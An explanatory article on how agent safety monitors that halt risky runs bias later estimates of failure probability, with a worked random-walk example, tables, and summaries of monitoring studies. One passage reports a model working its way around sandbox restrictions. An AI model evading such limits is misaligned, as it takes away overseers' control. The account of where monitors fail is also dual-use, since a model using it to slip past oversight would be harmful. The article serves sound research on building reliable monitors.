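# How intervening on high-risk states biases committor estimates

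## What a committor is and what a stopped run hides

A committor is the probability that a random process, starting from its current state, reaches one set of end states before another. Chemists and climate scientists have long used committors to study rare transitions. Researchers who build AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks by calling tools) now compute versions of the committor, mostly under other names, so that a monitor can intervene before a run goes wrong. But once a monitor has ended a run, nobody learns how that run would have ended, so anyone who re-estimates the committor from the monitor's records has to account for the missing outcomes.

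### The quantity

A *state* is everything about the process at one moment that affects what happens next. For an agent, that means the task, the transcript so far, and the condition of the files, accounts and machines it can access. A *run* is the sequence of states from the start of a task to its end. A run can end in the safe set A, which contains the states in which it has finished harmlessly, or in the failure set B, which contains the states in which the undesired event has happened, such as the deletion of a database or the leak of a password. The committor q(x) is the probability that a run now in state x reaches B before A if nobody intervenes.

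The last clause of that definition matters because a committor depends on the policy followed from the state onward. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026), which applies the word "committor" to text generation, assigns two committors to the same half-finished text, one for a decoder that keeps a guidance technique switched on until the end and one for a decoder that drops it. (These committors measure the chance of success, so a high value is good.) Similarly, an agent that a monitor may halt has a different chance of failing from an agent left alone, and q(x) always refers to the agent left alone.

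Two values follow at once: q = 0 on A and q = 1 on B. For every state in between, consider a single step. The process moves from x to some next state, and from there its chance of failing is the committor of that next state. Averaging over the possible steps gives

q(x) = E[q(next state) | x].

If the system has finitely many states and P(x, y) is the probability of stepping from x to y, the committor satisfies q(x) = Σ P(x, y) q(y), which is one linear equation for each state outside A and B. *Extending Transition Path Theory* (Helfmann, Ribera Borrell et al., 2020) gives it in this form. The committor therefore stays constant on average along an undisturbed run. In any single run, it fluctuates randomly until it settles at 0 or 1. From a state where it is 0.7, it settles at 1 with probability 0.7.

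The equation depends on the Markov property, which requires the present state to include everything relevant from the past. A complete transcript plus a complete snapshot of the environment comes close, but no two runs will ever share such a state. Short summaries recur across runs but may omit something relevant.

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the simplest way to estimate the committor at x is to start N runs there, follow each one until it reaches A or B, and divide the number that reached B by N. *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* (Lucente, Rolland and colleagues, 2021) describes this method. When there are many states and few runs from each, a model can pool the data instead. In *Machine Learning of Committor Functions for Predicting High Impact Climate Events*, Lucente, Duffner and colleagues (2019) label a state 1 if the trajectory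 from it reached B first and 0 otherwise, then fit a neural network to the labels. Both methods assume that each run was followed until it reached A or B.

The committor comes from transition path theory, which studies how random systems cross from one region to another. In chemistry, A and B might be the folded and unfolded shapes of a protein (Aristoff, Johnson and colleagues, 2024, *The fast committor machine*). In the 2019 climate work, B is a strong El Niño and A is the passing of a deadline without one. The committor suits deployed agents because their serious failures are rare, so counting failures reveals little for a long time, while the states on the way to a failure are common and give warning.

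In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network on recorded agent runs from four benchmarks. After each step, the network estimates the probability that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps. If that number is infinite, it estimates the probability that the run will eventually fail. They set the alarm threshold so that nominally one in ten successful runs would trigger it. The monitor then warned on 56.1% to 93.0% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark. Unfinished runs therefore contain usable signs of trouble, though the monitor missed more than two in five failures on the hardest benchmark.

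Huang and colleagues derived their training targets from completed runs. *StopLoss* (2026), another monitor that halts agents, also does this, labeling every window of steps from a failed run "abort" once the final verdict is known. A run that the monitor halts has no final verdict from which to label its earlier steps.

### Monitors that act on it

In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that computes the probability explicitly. They tested it on, among other systems, a simulated household agent driven by GPT-4o-mini. A domain expert picks yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. The monitor reduces each raw observation to a short vector of these facts' truth values, called the abstract state. Wang and colleagues recorded 30 runs per task, counted the transitions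 between abstract states, and turned the counts into a Markov chain. The estimated chance of moving from "stove off, agent in kitchen" to "stove on" is 31/184, or 16.85%. They add a small constant to the count of every physically possible transition, so that the chain doesn't assign zero probability to one that never occurred in the 30 runs.

During a run, ProbGuard looks up the current abstract state and computes the probability of never entering an unsafe state from there. If every run that stays safe eventually finishes in A, this probability is 1 − q. The monitor intervenes when it drops below a threshold θ, so with θ = 0.9 it intervenes whenever q exceeds 0.1. In "stop" mode the monitor ends the run. In "reflect" mode it adds a written risk alert to the agent's prompt and lets the agent continue, so the run still reaches an outcome, but with the alert in its prompt.

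In stop mode, a strict monitor hides how most runs would have ended. When Wang and colleagues ran the agent without monitoring, it did something unsafe in 40.63% of runs and completed the task in the other 59.38%. In stop mode with θ = 0.9, 2.60% of runs were unsafe and 10.42% completed the task. The other 87% did neither, presumably because the monitor had halted them. Subtracting the stop-mode figures from the unmonitored ones suggests that about 38 of those 87 percentage points would have turned unsafe and about 49 would have completed the task. This estimate assumes that the mix of tasks and the agent's behaviour before an alarm were the same in both conditions. It also requires unmonitored runs, which an operator whose monitor is always on doesn't have.

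ProbGuard as tested does not have this problem, because Wang and colleagues collected their traces before deployment and kept the chain fixed while the monitor was running. They left online updates to future work, and the problem arises if those updates use monitored runs.

Developers already have records of stopped runs. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company suspended internal use of a model built for very long autonomous tasks after the model worked its way around sandbox restrictions. OpenAI later restored limited access with a new monitor that checks the whole trajectory, as it develops, for signs that the model is bypassing a constraint. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews it and may let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI gives no formula for the monitor's score, so it may or may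 not approximate a committor. Either way, data will be missing because sessions that look dangerous are paused and some never resume. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after access returned, which is welcome but leaves very few failures to use in any estimate.

### A walk with an alarm

The effects are easiest to check on a system small enough to solve by hand. One such system is a random walk on the states 0 to 10 that moves up or down by one with equal probability at each step. State 0 is the safe set A and state 10 is the failure set B. The one-step equation is q(i) = ½ q(i − 1) + ½ q(i + 1), so each value lies halfway between its neighbours, and the values form a straight line from q(0) = 0 to q(10) = 1. This gives q(i) = i/10. Every run starts at state 3, so without intervention it fails with probability 0.3.

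Now add a monitor that sees the state and stops the run the moment it reaches 7, where the committor is 0.7. The probability of an alarm follows from the same argument with 7 in the place of 10: from state i below 7 it is i/7, and from the start it is 3/7, or about 0.43. The remaining 4/7 of runs reach 0 without an alarm. No run can get to 10 without passing through 7, so this monitor prevents every failure. Here is what happens to 1,000 runs on average:

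| Course of the run if left alone | Number of runs | Ending in the monitored log |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches 0 without touching 7 | 571 | Safe |
| Touches 7, later reaches 0 | 129 | None: stopped at 7 |
| Touches 7, later reaches 10 | 300 | None: stopped at 7 |

The log does not distinguish between the last two rows, because all 429 stopped runs finish on the same state. The count of 300 that were heading for failure comes from the formula for q, which a real operator does not have.

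Stopping runs at 7 removes more from the log than their endings. A fair walk from 3 takes 21 steps on average to reach 0 or 10, but only 12 to reach 0 or 7, so the monitor removes an average of nine steps per run, all of them after the alarm. The log never shows states 8 and 9 or the recoveries in which a run reaches 7 and then moves back down.

For a real agent, the log of a stopped run typically contains:

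- the task and the starting conditions;
- the agent's actions and the observations that came back, up to the alarm;
- the monitor's score at each step, the threshold, and the time of the alarm.

The log of a stopped run lacks everything after the stop: the states the run would have passed through, how long it would have lasted, whether the agent would have noticed its own mistake, and whether the run would have ended in A or B. If the operator did not record which version of the monitor was running, or whether a human overruled it, the log also lacks the reason this run stopped and a similar one continued.

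### Outcomes that go missing for a reason

*Truncation* means cutting a recorded run short before it reaches A or B. (Statisticians usually call this censoring.) Its effect on an estimate depends on why the run stopped. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats a run that exhausts a fixed step budget as administratively censored, because an outside rule ended it for reasons unrelated to how the agent was doing. A run that breaks off because the agent produced malformed output does not count as administratively censored, since malformed output is itself a sign of trouble. The paper also distinguishes the step budget from an evaluator who stops a run adaptively because of how the agent appears to be doing, which is what a safety monitor does.

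Several repairs rely on the fact that a monitor that reads only the recorded part of a run adds no information beyond that record. In the walk, a run stopped at 7 is no more likely to fail than any other run at 7. The stop is informative only when comparing runs in different states, because the monitor picks out the states from which failure is likely.

This general problem is called *selective labels*, where outcomes are observable only for the cases that an earlier decision let through. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant. Released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants, so a predictive model tested only on them may look better or worse than it is.

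The missing outcomes are also a bigger problem for relaxing a monitor than for tightening it. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a lending company that wanted to compare an algorithm with its loan officers. When the algorithm would have refused a loan that an officer had granted, the repayment record showed which was right. The company had no such record for loans that the algorithm would have granted but an officer had refused. Someone who wants to relax an agent monitor, say by moving the alarm in the walk from 7 to 8, has the same problem, because the old alarm prevented the outcomes they need.

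Monitoring an agent differs from a bail hearing in two ways that matter for the repairs. First, a judge decides once, while a monitor decides at every step and leaves usable data from the part of the run before the alarm. Second, an automatic monitor's inputs can be logged in full, whereas D'Amour points out that human decision-makers may act on "intangibles" that nobody records. An arrangement like OpenAI's, in which a user chooses whether a paused session continues, brings back the problem of unrecorded human judgment, because the flagged sessions that reach an ending are the ones somebody judged harmless.

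In the walk, the chance of a missing outcome is exactly proportional to the committor in every state below the alarm. A run in state i has a committor of i/10 and is stopped before it ends with probability i/7, which is 10/7 times the committor. One run in seven is stopped from state 1, six in seven from state 6, and all of them at state 7. The outcomes that remain in the log are all safe. Anyone who retrains on this log must either drop the stopped runs or label them, and the obvious ways of doing so all bias the new committor.

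## Choosing which failure probability to estimate

People use the phrase "the risk at this state" for several different probabilities, which can be far apart for the same agent in the same state. An operator who re-estimates risk from a monitored log without choosing among them will usually get one that depends on the monitor. Four quantities cover most of what operators want to know:

- The *committor* q(x) is the probability of failure from x if nobody intervenes from then on.
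- The *residual risk* is the probability of failure from x with the present monitor still switched on.
- The *one-pass risk* is the probability of failure from x if the operator ignores the next alarm but acts on any later one.
- The *intervention gain* is the expected utility of intervening at x minus the expected utility of not intervening. It is not a probability, and it can be negative.

### The walk at states 3 and 7

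In the walk, the committor is 0.3 at state 3 and 0.7 at state 7. The residual risk is 0 at both, because the alarm at 7 prevents every failure.

The one-pass risk depends on what the monitor does after someone lets a run continue past an alarm. Suppose it re-arms only when the run drops below 7, so another alarm requires a new upward crossing. From 7, the run fails if it reaches 10 before 6. The failure probability again rises linearly, now from 0 at state 6 to 1 at state 10, so it is 1/4 at state 7. From state 3, the run first has to reach 7, which has probability 3/7, so the one-pass risk is 3/7 × 1/4 = 3/28, or about 0.11.

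| Quantity | At state 3 | At state 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Committor | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Residual risk | 0 | 0 |
| One-pass risk, if the monitor re-arms below 7 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| One-pass risk, if the monitor checks again at every step | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the override lapses at once. The monitor stops the run on the next step if the run moves up to 8, or on its return to 7 if it moves down. An override might instead switch the monitor off for the rest of the run, and then the one-pass risk equals the committor. So "we ignored the alarm" can describe a risk of 0, 0.25 or 0.7 at state 7, depending on how long the software keeps the override active, which an operator might not think to write down.

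Of 1,000 runs, 429 raise an alarm. If the operator ignores the first alarm in each run but the monitor re-arms, 107 of the 429 fail, 46 finish safely, and the monitor stops the other 276 when they return to 7. An operator who let flagged runs continue to see how they ended, but left the monitor on, would therefore count failures in a quarter of them, although seven in ten would have failed if none had been stopped.

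### Which use needs which quantity

Someone measuring how often an agent tends towards some undesired behaviour needs the committor, averaged over the states in which its tasks begin. Someone retraining the score that triggers the alarm also needs the committor. Someone reporting how much harm still gets through in deployment needs the residual risk. A reviewer deciding whether to release a single paused session while the monitor keeps running, as in the arrangement OpenAI described, needs the one-pass risk. Someone setting a rule for when to intervene needs the intervention gain.

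Medical statisticians face the same choice, since many of the patients in their records start a treatment partway through. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, used the example of 2,045 Dutch patients who had begun dialysis, some of whom later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, they used four methods to estimate the chance of dying within ten years if nobody received transplants, and got 59–62%. With transplants allocated as they were at the time, the chance was about 43%. The chance of dying before getting a transplant was about 34%. The 59–62% corresponds to the committor and the 43% to the residual risk.

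The 34% has a separate counterpart only when the agent can still fail after the monitor intervenes. This can happen with a monitor like ProbGuard in its "reflect" mode, where the agent carries on after a warning, but not with one that halts runs.

Researchers often don't state which probability they are estimating. Van Geloven and colleagues cite 16 models of death on dialysis from a systematic review. For five of them, researchers ended each patient's record at the transplant, which implicitly targets the risk of death without transplants, but never explained how this affected the meaning of the estimated risk. For another five, researchers did not report how they had handled transplants.

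Confusing the two risks does the most damage when the estimate is used to decide who gets treated. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* reports that British guidelines recommend considering statins for anyone whose score on QRISK, a model of cardiovascular risk, exceeds 10%. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Invited Commentary*, point out that offering treatment to high scorers assumes that the score is the risk without treatment. But the developers of QRISK3 ignored statins that people started during the follow-up, so the score already reflects part of the drugs' benefit. Van Geloven and colleagues warn that anyone who reads it as the untreated risk will underestimate that risk and may treat too few people.

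The walk is an extreme case. The residual risk is 0 in every state up to 7, so if an operator retrained the alarm on that risk, the alarm would never fire and the failure rate would return to 0.3.

### Why a monitored log gives the residual risk

Every run in the log comes from the agent and the monitor acting together. Among runs that passed through a given state, the fraction that reached B therefore estimates the chance that the combined system fails after reaching that state. This fraction does not separate the agent's contribution from the monitor's.

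Below the alarm, the residual risk in the walk satisfies the same one-step equation as the committor, so its value at each state is the average of its values at the two neighbouring states. Only the upper boundary condition differs, with the committor equal to 1 at state 10 and the residual risk equal to 0 at state 7. A model fitted to the monitored log can therefore estimate the residual risk well. It will also pass a calibration test on new runs if the same monitor was on when they were recorded.

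It will stop passing when the monitor changes. Suppose a halt takes effect only two steps after the alarm, perhaps because another process has to act on it. With the alarm at 7, a run can get no further than 9 before the halt, so the residual risk from the start is still 0. If the operator moves the alarm to 8, a run that steps up twice after the alarm reaches 10 before the halt. Three runs in eight raise an alarm, and one in four of those reaches 10, so the residual risk from the start becomes 3/8 × 1/4 = 3/32, or about 0.09. The committor at state 3 is 0.3 under both settings.

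A residual risk is meaningful only for a specific monitor version, threshold and response speed. An operator who pools logs from before and after a threshold change gets a mixture of two residual risks that describes neither configuration.

### When a failure probability is not enough to decide

A high failure probability means that continuing is likely to go badly, but it doesn't indicate whether the available intervention would do better. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) give the examples of an agent that has opened the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, and one that has emailed the wrong person, which may not be. The two runs could have the same failure probability even if a correction would help only the first.

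Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how much a controller loses by ignoring this difference. Their agents were two small open models in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. For each recorded run they chose decision points, replayed the run up to each point, and checked that the replay matched the original step by step. From each point they then tried every available action: letting the agent continue to the end, handing over to the simulator's built-in planner, and quitting. Success scored 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, with small penalties for a handover and for each step. Because they knew all three outcomes at every point, they could compute a controller's *regret*, the average amount by which its choices scored below the best action.

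The models were of the same kind, used the same 26 features and the same kind of decision rule, and differed only in the label. Regret was 0.513 with failure labels, 0.094 with the utility of the intervention as the label, and 0.069 with separate predictions for continuing and intervening. Regret also fell, from 0.295 to 0.098, in a second set of decision points spread through the middle of runs.

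Zhang and colleagues found that better calibration did not reduce regret. They recalibrated the agent's stated confidence with Platt scaling, which passes a score through a fitted S-shaped curve. Calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318. Regret did not change because an increasing curve keeps the states in the same order, so any cut-off on the new score selects the same states as some cut-off on the old one. Among the states with a predicted failure probability above 0.7, handing over was the best action in 46% and quitting in 48%, and the two kinds of state were mixed together all along the scale.

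These numbers come from favourable conditions. The planner could rescue many runs that the agent would have lost, so ignoring the value of intervening leads to high regret. On two question-answering benchmarks, where the intervention was only a prompt for the same model to check its answer, a controller trained on intervention outcomes reduced regret by 0.03 and 0.02, and the smaller reduction was within the noise.

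A more realistic test used 300 new household tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the system taking over. The controller trained on intervention outcomes handed over in 35% of tasks and succeeded in 45%, while the controller triggered by predicted failure handed over in 48% and succeeded in 37%. The first controller's average utility was still only 0.020. The second's was −0.146, which is worse than the −0.010 it would have scored by quitting every task after one step.

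### Interventions that break good runs

An intervention can also cause a run to fail when it would otherwise have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic to predict whether an agent's run would fail. On unseen tasks, its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it scored a randomly chosen failing example higher than a randomly chosen successful one 94% of the time. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning to the agent's context.

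On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the agent MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded in 64% of tasks without the critic and 38% with it. Another agent, GLM-4.7, stayed at 70.3% when the critic was added. Vasudev and colleagues tried six alarm thresholds for a third agent, Qwen-3-8B, and it did worse at every threshold than it did without interventions. At the standard threshold, critic-guided interventions gave a success rate of 51%, and equally frequent interventions at random moments gave 49%. Most of the damage therefore came from interrupting the agent, and using the critic to choose the moment made little difference.

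Their break-even rule takes three rates, which they estimated by running the same tasks with and without the critic. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of the original successes that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is

pr − (1 − p)d,

which is positive when p > d/(r + d). They call this break-even failure rate p*.

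In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen-3-8B, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so p* was 0.56/0.68, or about 82%. The agent failed 89% of the tasks without intervention, so the rule predicted a small benefit of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best variant raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%, a gain of 2.8 points.

The rule correctly predicted the direction of the change, but its prediction of the size is less reliable. The agent failed 94% of the tasks in the full set, and at that failure rate the pilot's r and d predict a gain of about 8 points. An agent that succeeds at one task in nine also provides few successes for estimating d.

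The rule also counts every unfinished task as a failure, which suits a critic meant to get more tasks done. For a monitor that halts runs, r is 0 because halting never completes a task. Then p* = 1, and a monitor following the rule would never halt a run. This is wrong for an operator who will accept some unfinished work to prevent a database from being deleted. The failure set B has to contain the undesired event itself, and the utilities should account for the harm of an unfinished task.

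### Why the committor still matters

Estimating the value of intervening without the committor may not be enough in general, although it reduced the regret to 0.094 in the main experiment by Zhang and colleagues. The planner in that experiment tended to fail in the same states as the agent, so its predicted value also contained information about whether the agent would fail if it continued.

With the planner cut off after two steps, the intervention gain became a worse guide than the failure probability, with a regret of 0.316 against 0.232. Predicting both reduced the regret to 0.106. These figures come from six runs with 16 test points each, so their exact sizes are uncertain, but the pattern follows from the definition of the intervention gain as a difference between two terms, one of which uses the committor as its risk.

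For a monitor whose only action is to stop the run, the committor can be all that the decision needs. Let a safe finish be worth 1, a failure −L, and a stopped run s. If the alternative to stopping is to let the run go to its end, the gain from stopping is

s − [(1 − q) − Lq],

which is positive when q > (1 − s)/(1 + L). With s = 0 and L = 9, the threshold is 0.1, so a monitor that stops runs at that level, as ProbGuard does with θ = 0.9, suits an operator who considers a failure nine times as bad as a success is good. Zhang and colleagues derive a similar case with an intervention that always produces the right answer. With their costs, the best rule is to intervene whenever the failure probability exceeds 1/15.

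The simple threshold no longer works if s varies between states. Stopping an agent before it touches a database does little harm, while stopping it halfway through moving the data could be as bad as the failure. Similarly, Lin and colleagues say that a threshold on risk is optimal for deciding when to hand a case to an expert if doing so carries a fixed loss, but otherwise the rule also needs the expert's expected loss on that case.

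The intervention gain also depends on whether "not intervening" means letting the run finish or leaving the monitor another chance to stop it. Take the walk at state 7 with s = 0 and L = 1. If nobody will step in later, continuing is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so stopping gains 0.4. Now suppose a second, fully reliable alarm will stop the run if it reaches 9. From 7, the run reaches 0 before 9 with probability 2/9 and otherwise ends in a harmless stop, so continuing is worth about 0.22, and stopping at 7 loses that amount. The intervention gain changes from positive to negative, although the committor at state 7 is 0.7 in both cases. The new value can still be calculated from the committor, because the chance of finishing safely before the second alarm is 1 − q(7)/q(9) = 1 − 0.7/0.9 = 2/9.

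The committor legitimately describes how an agent behaves when left alone, and an operator can want to know that without planning to intervene. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, defend prediction models in psychiatry on similar grounds. They call another group's claim that models without a causal basis may be futile or harmful overstated, because such models are meant to estimate the probability of an outcome rather than the effect of changing something.

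It is also the harder of the two terms to obtain from a monitored system, because the record of a stopped run ends at the alarm. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with ordinary logs, which show only the outcome of the action taken, so they had to replay their runs and try the other actions.

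## How the label given to stopped runs biases the committor

Zhang and colleagues replayed their stopped runs, but an operator who cannot do this must decide how to treat those runs when retraining. The operator might label them safe because nothing bad happened, label them failures because the monitor predicted failure, or trust neither label and drop them from the data. These choices produce very different committor estimates from the same log, and in the walk all three estimates are wrong.

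Here, the estimate at a state is the share of runs reaching it that are labeled "failure". Each run counts once per state, when it first arrives there.

### A monitor that catches every run

With the alarm at 7 and no misses, the estimates are:

| Treatment of stopped runs | State 3 (start) | State 6 | State 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True committor | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Labelled safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
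| Dropped | 0 | 0 | No runs left |
| Labelled failure | 0.43 | 0.86 | 1 |

Labeling the stopped runs safe, or dropping them, makes the committor estimate 0 at every state below 7, because no recorded run can reach 10.

With failure labels, every alarm counts as a failure, so the estimate at state i is the probability of an alarm, i/7. A run must reach state 7 before it can fail, and from there it fails with probability 0.7. The true committor is therefore i/7 × 0.7, and the estimate is too high because it omits the factor of 0.7.

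The same reasoning applies to any monitor that stops every run once its committor reaches some level c. Labelling the stopped runs as failures inflates the estimated committor below c by a factor of up to 1/c, so a more cautious monitor, which stops runs at a lower level, biases the estimate more. The factor is about 1.4 for an alarm at 0.7 and could be as high as 10 for an alarm at 0.1, the level at which ProbGuard intervened in the test described earlier.

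The ProbGuard results show roughly how large the bias can be for an agent driven by a language model. The household agent did something unsafe in 40.6% of unmonitored runs. In stop mode, about 87% of runs were halted before reaching an ending. An estimate of the unsafe rate from the stop-mode log alone would be 2.6% if the halted runs were labeled safe, 20% if they were dropped, and 90% if they were labeled failures.

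A wrong label can also affect a run's earlier steps, because some training methods label every step by how the run ended, as StopLoss does with failed runs. In the walk, a run that reaches 7 takes about 13 steps to get there, so one wrong label produces about 13 wrong training examples, many of them in low-risk states.

### A monitor that misses one alarmed run in five

Real monitors miss some runs, so the log still contains some failures. Suppose that when a run first reaches 7, the monitor stops it with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it alone until it ends. Of 1,000 runs, 429 reach 7. The monitor stops 343 of them and misses 86, of which 60 fail and 26 finish safely.

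The true committor at the start is still 0.30. Labeling the stopped runs safe gives an estimate of 60/1,000, or 0.06. Dropping them gives 60/657, or 0.09, because they no longer count in the denominator. Labeling them failures gives 403/1,000, or 0.40.

| Treatment of stopped runs | State 3 (start) | State 6 | State 7 | State 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True committor | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
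| Labelled safe | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Dropped | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Labelled failure | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

Dropping the stopped runs biases the committor estimate only below state 7. At state 7, chance alone decides which runs stay in the data, so the 86 missed runs are a random sample of the 429, and seven in ten of them fail. The monitor has already missed every run that reaches state 8, and nobody will stop these runs later, so their labels are true whatever the operator does with the stopped runs.

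From state 3, however, a run stays in the data if it never reaches 7 or if the monitor misses it there. Every run that would fail has to reach 7 first, and the monitor misses only one in five of these. Most runs that would finish safely never reach 7, and 597 out of 700 stay in the data. Dropping the stopped runs therefore removes 80% of the failures but only 15% of the safe finishes. In general, dropping doesn't bias the estimate at a state if a run's chance of staying in the data from there doesn't depend on whether it would fail.

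Dropping stopped runs gives the correct value at state 8 only because the monitor has one chance per run. If the monitor checked on every visit to 7, again missing one time in five, dropping would give a committor of 0.97 at 8 instead of 0.80. A run at 8 can fail without returning to 7, but to finish safely it must pass back through 7, where the monitor will probably stop it. Dropping therefore removes mostly runs that would have ended safely, which biases the estimate upward instead of downward.

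The misses also need to be random. If the monitor tends to miss the runs whose problems are hardest to detect, or if a user resumes only the paused sessions that look harmless, the runs that get past 7 are not typical of those that reach it, and the estimate at 7 is wrong as well.

### Failure labels make the alarm creep towards the start

The bias grows when the retrained committor decides which runs to stop next. Suppose the operator always stops a run where the estimated committor is at least 0.7, and after each round of 1,000 runs refits the committor on that round alone. With a monitor that misses nothing and failure labels, the alarm moves down:

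| Round | Alarm at state | Runs stopped | Stopped runs that would have finished safely | Estimate at the start after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 429 | 129 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 5 | 600 | 300 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 4 | 750 | 450 | 0.75 |
| 4 onwards | 3 | 1,000 | 700 | 1 |

After the first round, the estimate at state 5 is 5/7, or 0.71, so the alarm moves there. The next refit gives 4/5 at state 4, and the one after gives 3/4 at state 3. From the fourth round on, the monitor stops every run before its first step and the operator labels every run a failure, so the logged runs can no longer lower the estimate.

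On a walk with finer steps, each refit would multiply the committor at the alarm by 0.7. Using low-risk tasks would delay the round in which the monitor stops every task at the start, but would not prevent it. If the tasks began with a true committor of 0.01, this would happen in the thirteenth round.

Random misses can stop the alarm from moving to ever lower states. With the monitor that misses one alarmed run in five, the alarm moves from state 7 to 6, 5 and then 4, where it stays because the missed runs keep the estimate at state 3 down to 0.66, just under the threshold. The monitor still stops 60% of all runs, twice the share that would have failed without it.

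Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a similar process using 31,269 samples from intensive-care records, with a death rate of about 10%, and a model that predicted which patients would die. They assumed that when the model wrongly predicts a death, doctors switch the patient from treatment to palliative care and the patient dies. The record then appears to confirm the prediction. If an agent monitor raises a false alarm and an operator labels the stopped run a failure, the resulting training data is the same, even though the alarm did not make the run fail.

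The first model's threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 20% of the patients who survived. After every update, the threshold was reset to restore that rate on the available data, which included the altered labels. On held-out patients with correct labels, the false positive rate of a logistic regression still rose with the updates. It rose faster when the threshold was left unchanged, and more slowly when doctors followed the model only some of the time.

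The altered labels also made a random forest that was updated every year do worse than one trained on data up to 1997 and then left unchanged. Without the altered labels, the updated model did much better.

In a second study, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam, Chang and colleagues called the process error amplification and examined what speeds it up. One factor was how closely a model can fit its training labels. When the first model had a false positive rate of 0.2, a network with four hidden layers, which learned the wrong labels as readily as the right ones, deteriorated much faster than a logistic regression. At a rate of 0.1, the size of the model made no clear difference.

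Which false alarms became labels also mattered. They compared a model whose false positive rate was 0.1 with one whose rate was 0.2 but half of whose false alarms, chosen at random, kept their correct labels. Both produced about the same number of wrong labels at the first update, yet the second degraded considerably less. Lowering the false positive rate by raising the threshold corrects only the labels near the threshold, while random corrections supply true outcomes at every score above it. The random misses in the walk have the same effect.

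Adam and colleagues tried to find the wrong labels by checking, among other things, whether leaving a sample out improved the model. On credit-risk data, none of the methods beat chance at identifying labels altered by the model. The wrong labels all agree with the previous model's predictions, so they don't look like outliers. An operator who labelled stopped runs as failures would have the same difficulty, since each stopped run did resemble runs that fail.

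### Safe labels make the monitor switch itself off

If stopped runs are labeled safe and the monitor is perfect, the first refit estimates 0 for every state in the data. If the model also gives low values to states 8 and 9, for which it has no data, the new monitor never raises an alarm, and 300 of the 1,000 runs in the next round fail. Because every run in that round reaches its true ending, the next refit recovers i/10 and puts the alarm back at 7, so the following log contains no failures. The failure rate alternates between 0 and 0.3, averaging 0.15. Dropping the stopped runs causes the same alternation here, because the remaining runs are all safe.

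When the monitor misses some runs, the change is slower and harder to notice. With safe labels and a monitor that misses one alarmed run in five, the estimate at state 7 falls to 0.14 after the first round, but the missed runs still give an estimate of 0.8 at state 8. The alarm therefore moves to state 8 in the second round and state 9 in the third, then disappears. Every failing run must pass through the alarmed state, so the monitor catches 80% of failures in each of the first three rounds and the failure rate stays at 0.06. It jumps to 0.30 in the fourth round, with no earlier rise to warn an operator who watches only the failure rate.

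Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analysed such cycles for risk scores that guide interventions. They call it "naive updating" to replace a score with one fitted to outcomes that the old score influenced, without allowing for that influence. They prove that successive scores may settle at a point where they predict their own effect or end up alternating between two values, and argue that neither is desirable. The theorem assumes that the intervention varies smoothly with the score, so it does not cover a hard threshold like the alarm at 7, although the walk also ends up alternating.

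When the score is a single number, it either settles or ends up alternating between two values. A higher score brings more intervention and so fewer recorded failures, which lowers the score in the next round. Two such reversals cancel, so a higher score now produces a higher score two rounds later. The scores in even-numbered rounds therefore keep moving in one direction until they level off, and so do those in odd-numbered rounds. If both level off at the same value, the score settles. Otherwise, it alternates between the two values.

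With a small change to the walk, the estimates converge. Suppose the monitor stops each run that arrives at state 7 with probability r, its current estimate there, and the operator labels stopped runs safe. A share 1 − r of the runs continue and 70% of those fail, so the next estimate is 0.7(1 − r). Starting from 0.7, the estimates are 0.21, 0.55, 0.31, 0.48 and so on, converging to about 0.41. The monitor then stops 41% of the runs that arrive at state 7, and 41% of arrivals fail. The estimate correctly predicts how often the monitored system fails from state 7, but the committor there is still 0.7.

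Liley and colleagues also show that performance can get worse even when the model-fitting procedure improves. This can happen in the walk. A monitor that misses one alarmed run in five leaves 60 failures in the log for its successor to learn from, but a perfect monitor leaves none, so its successor performs worse.

### A hospital simulation of averted deaths

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated the medical counterpart of labelling stopped runs "safe" in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*. When a model correctly warns that a patient will die and doctors save the patient, the record shows dangerous signs followed by survival. The survival label is true, unlike a "safe" label on a stopped run, but a model trained on either will learn a risk that already includes the effect of the intervention.

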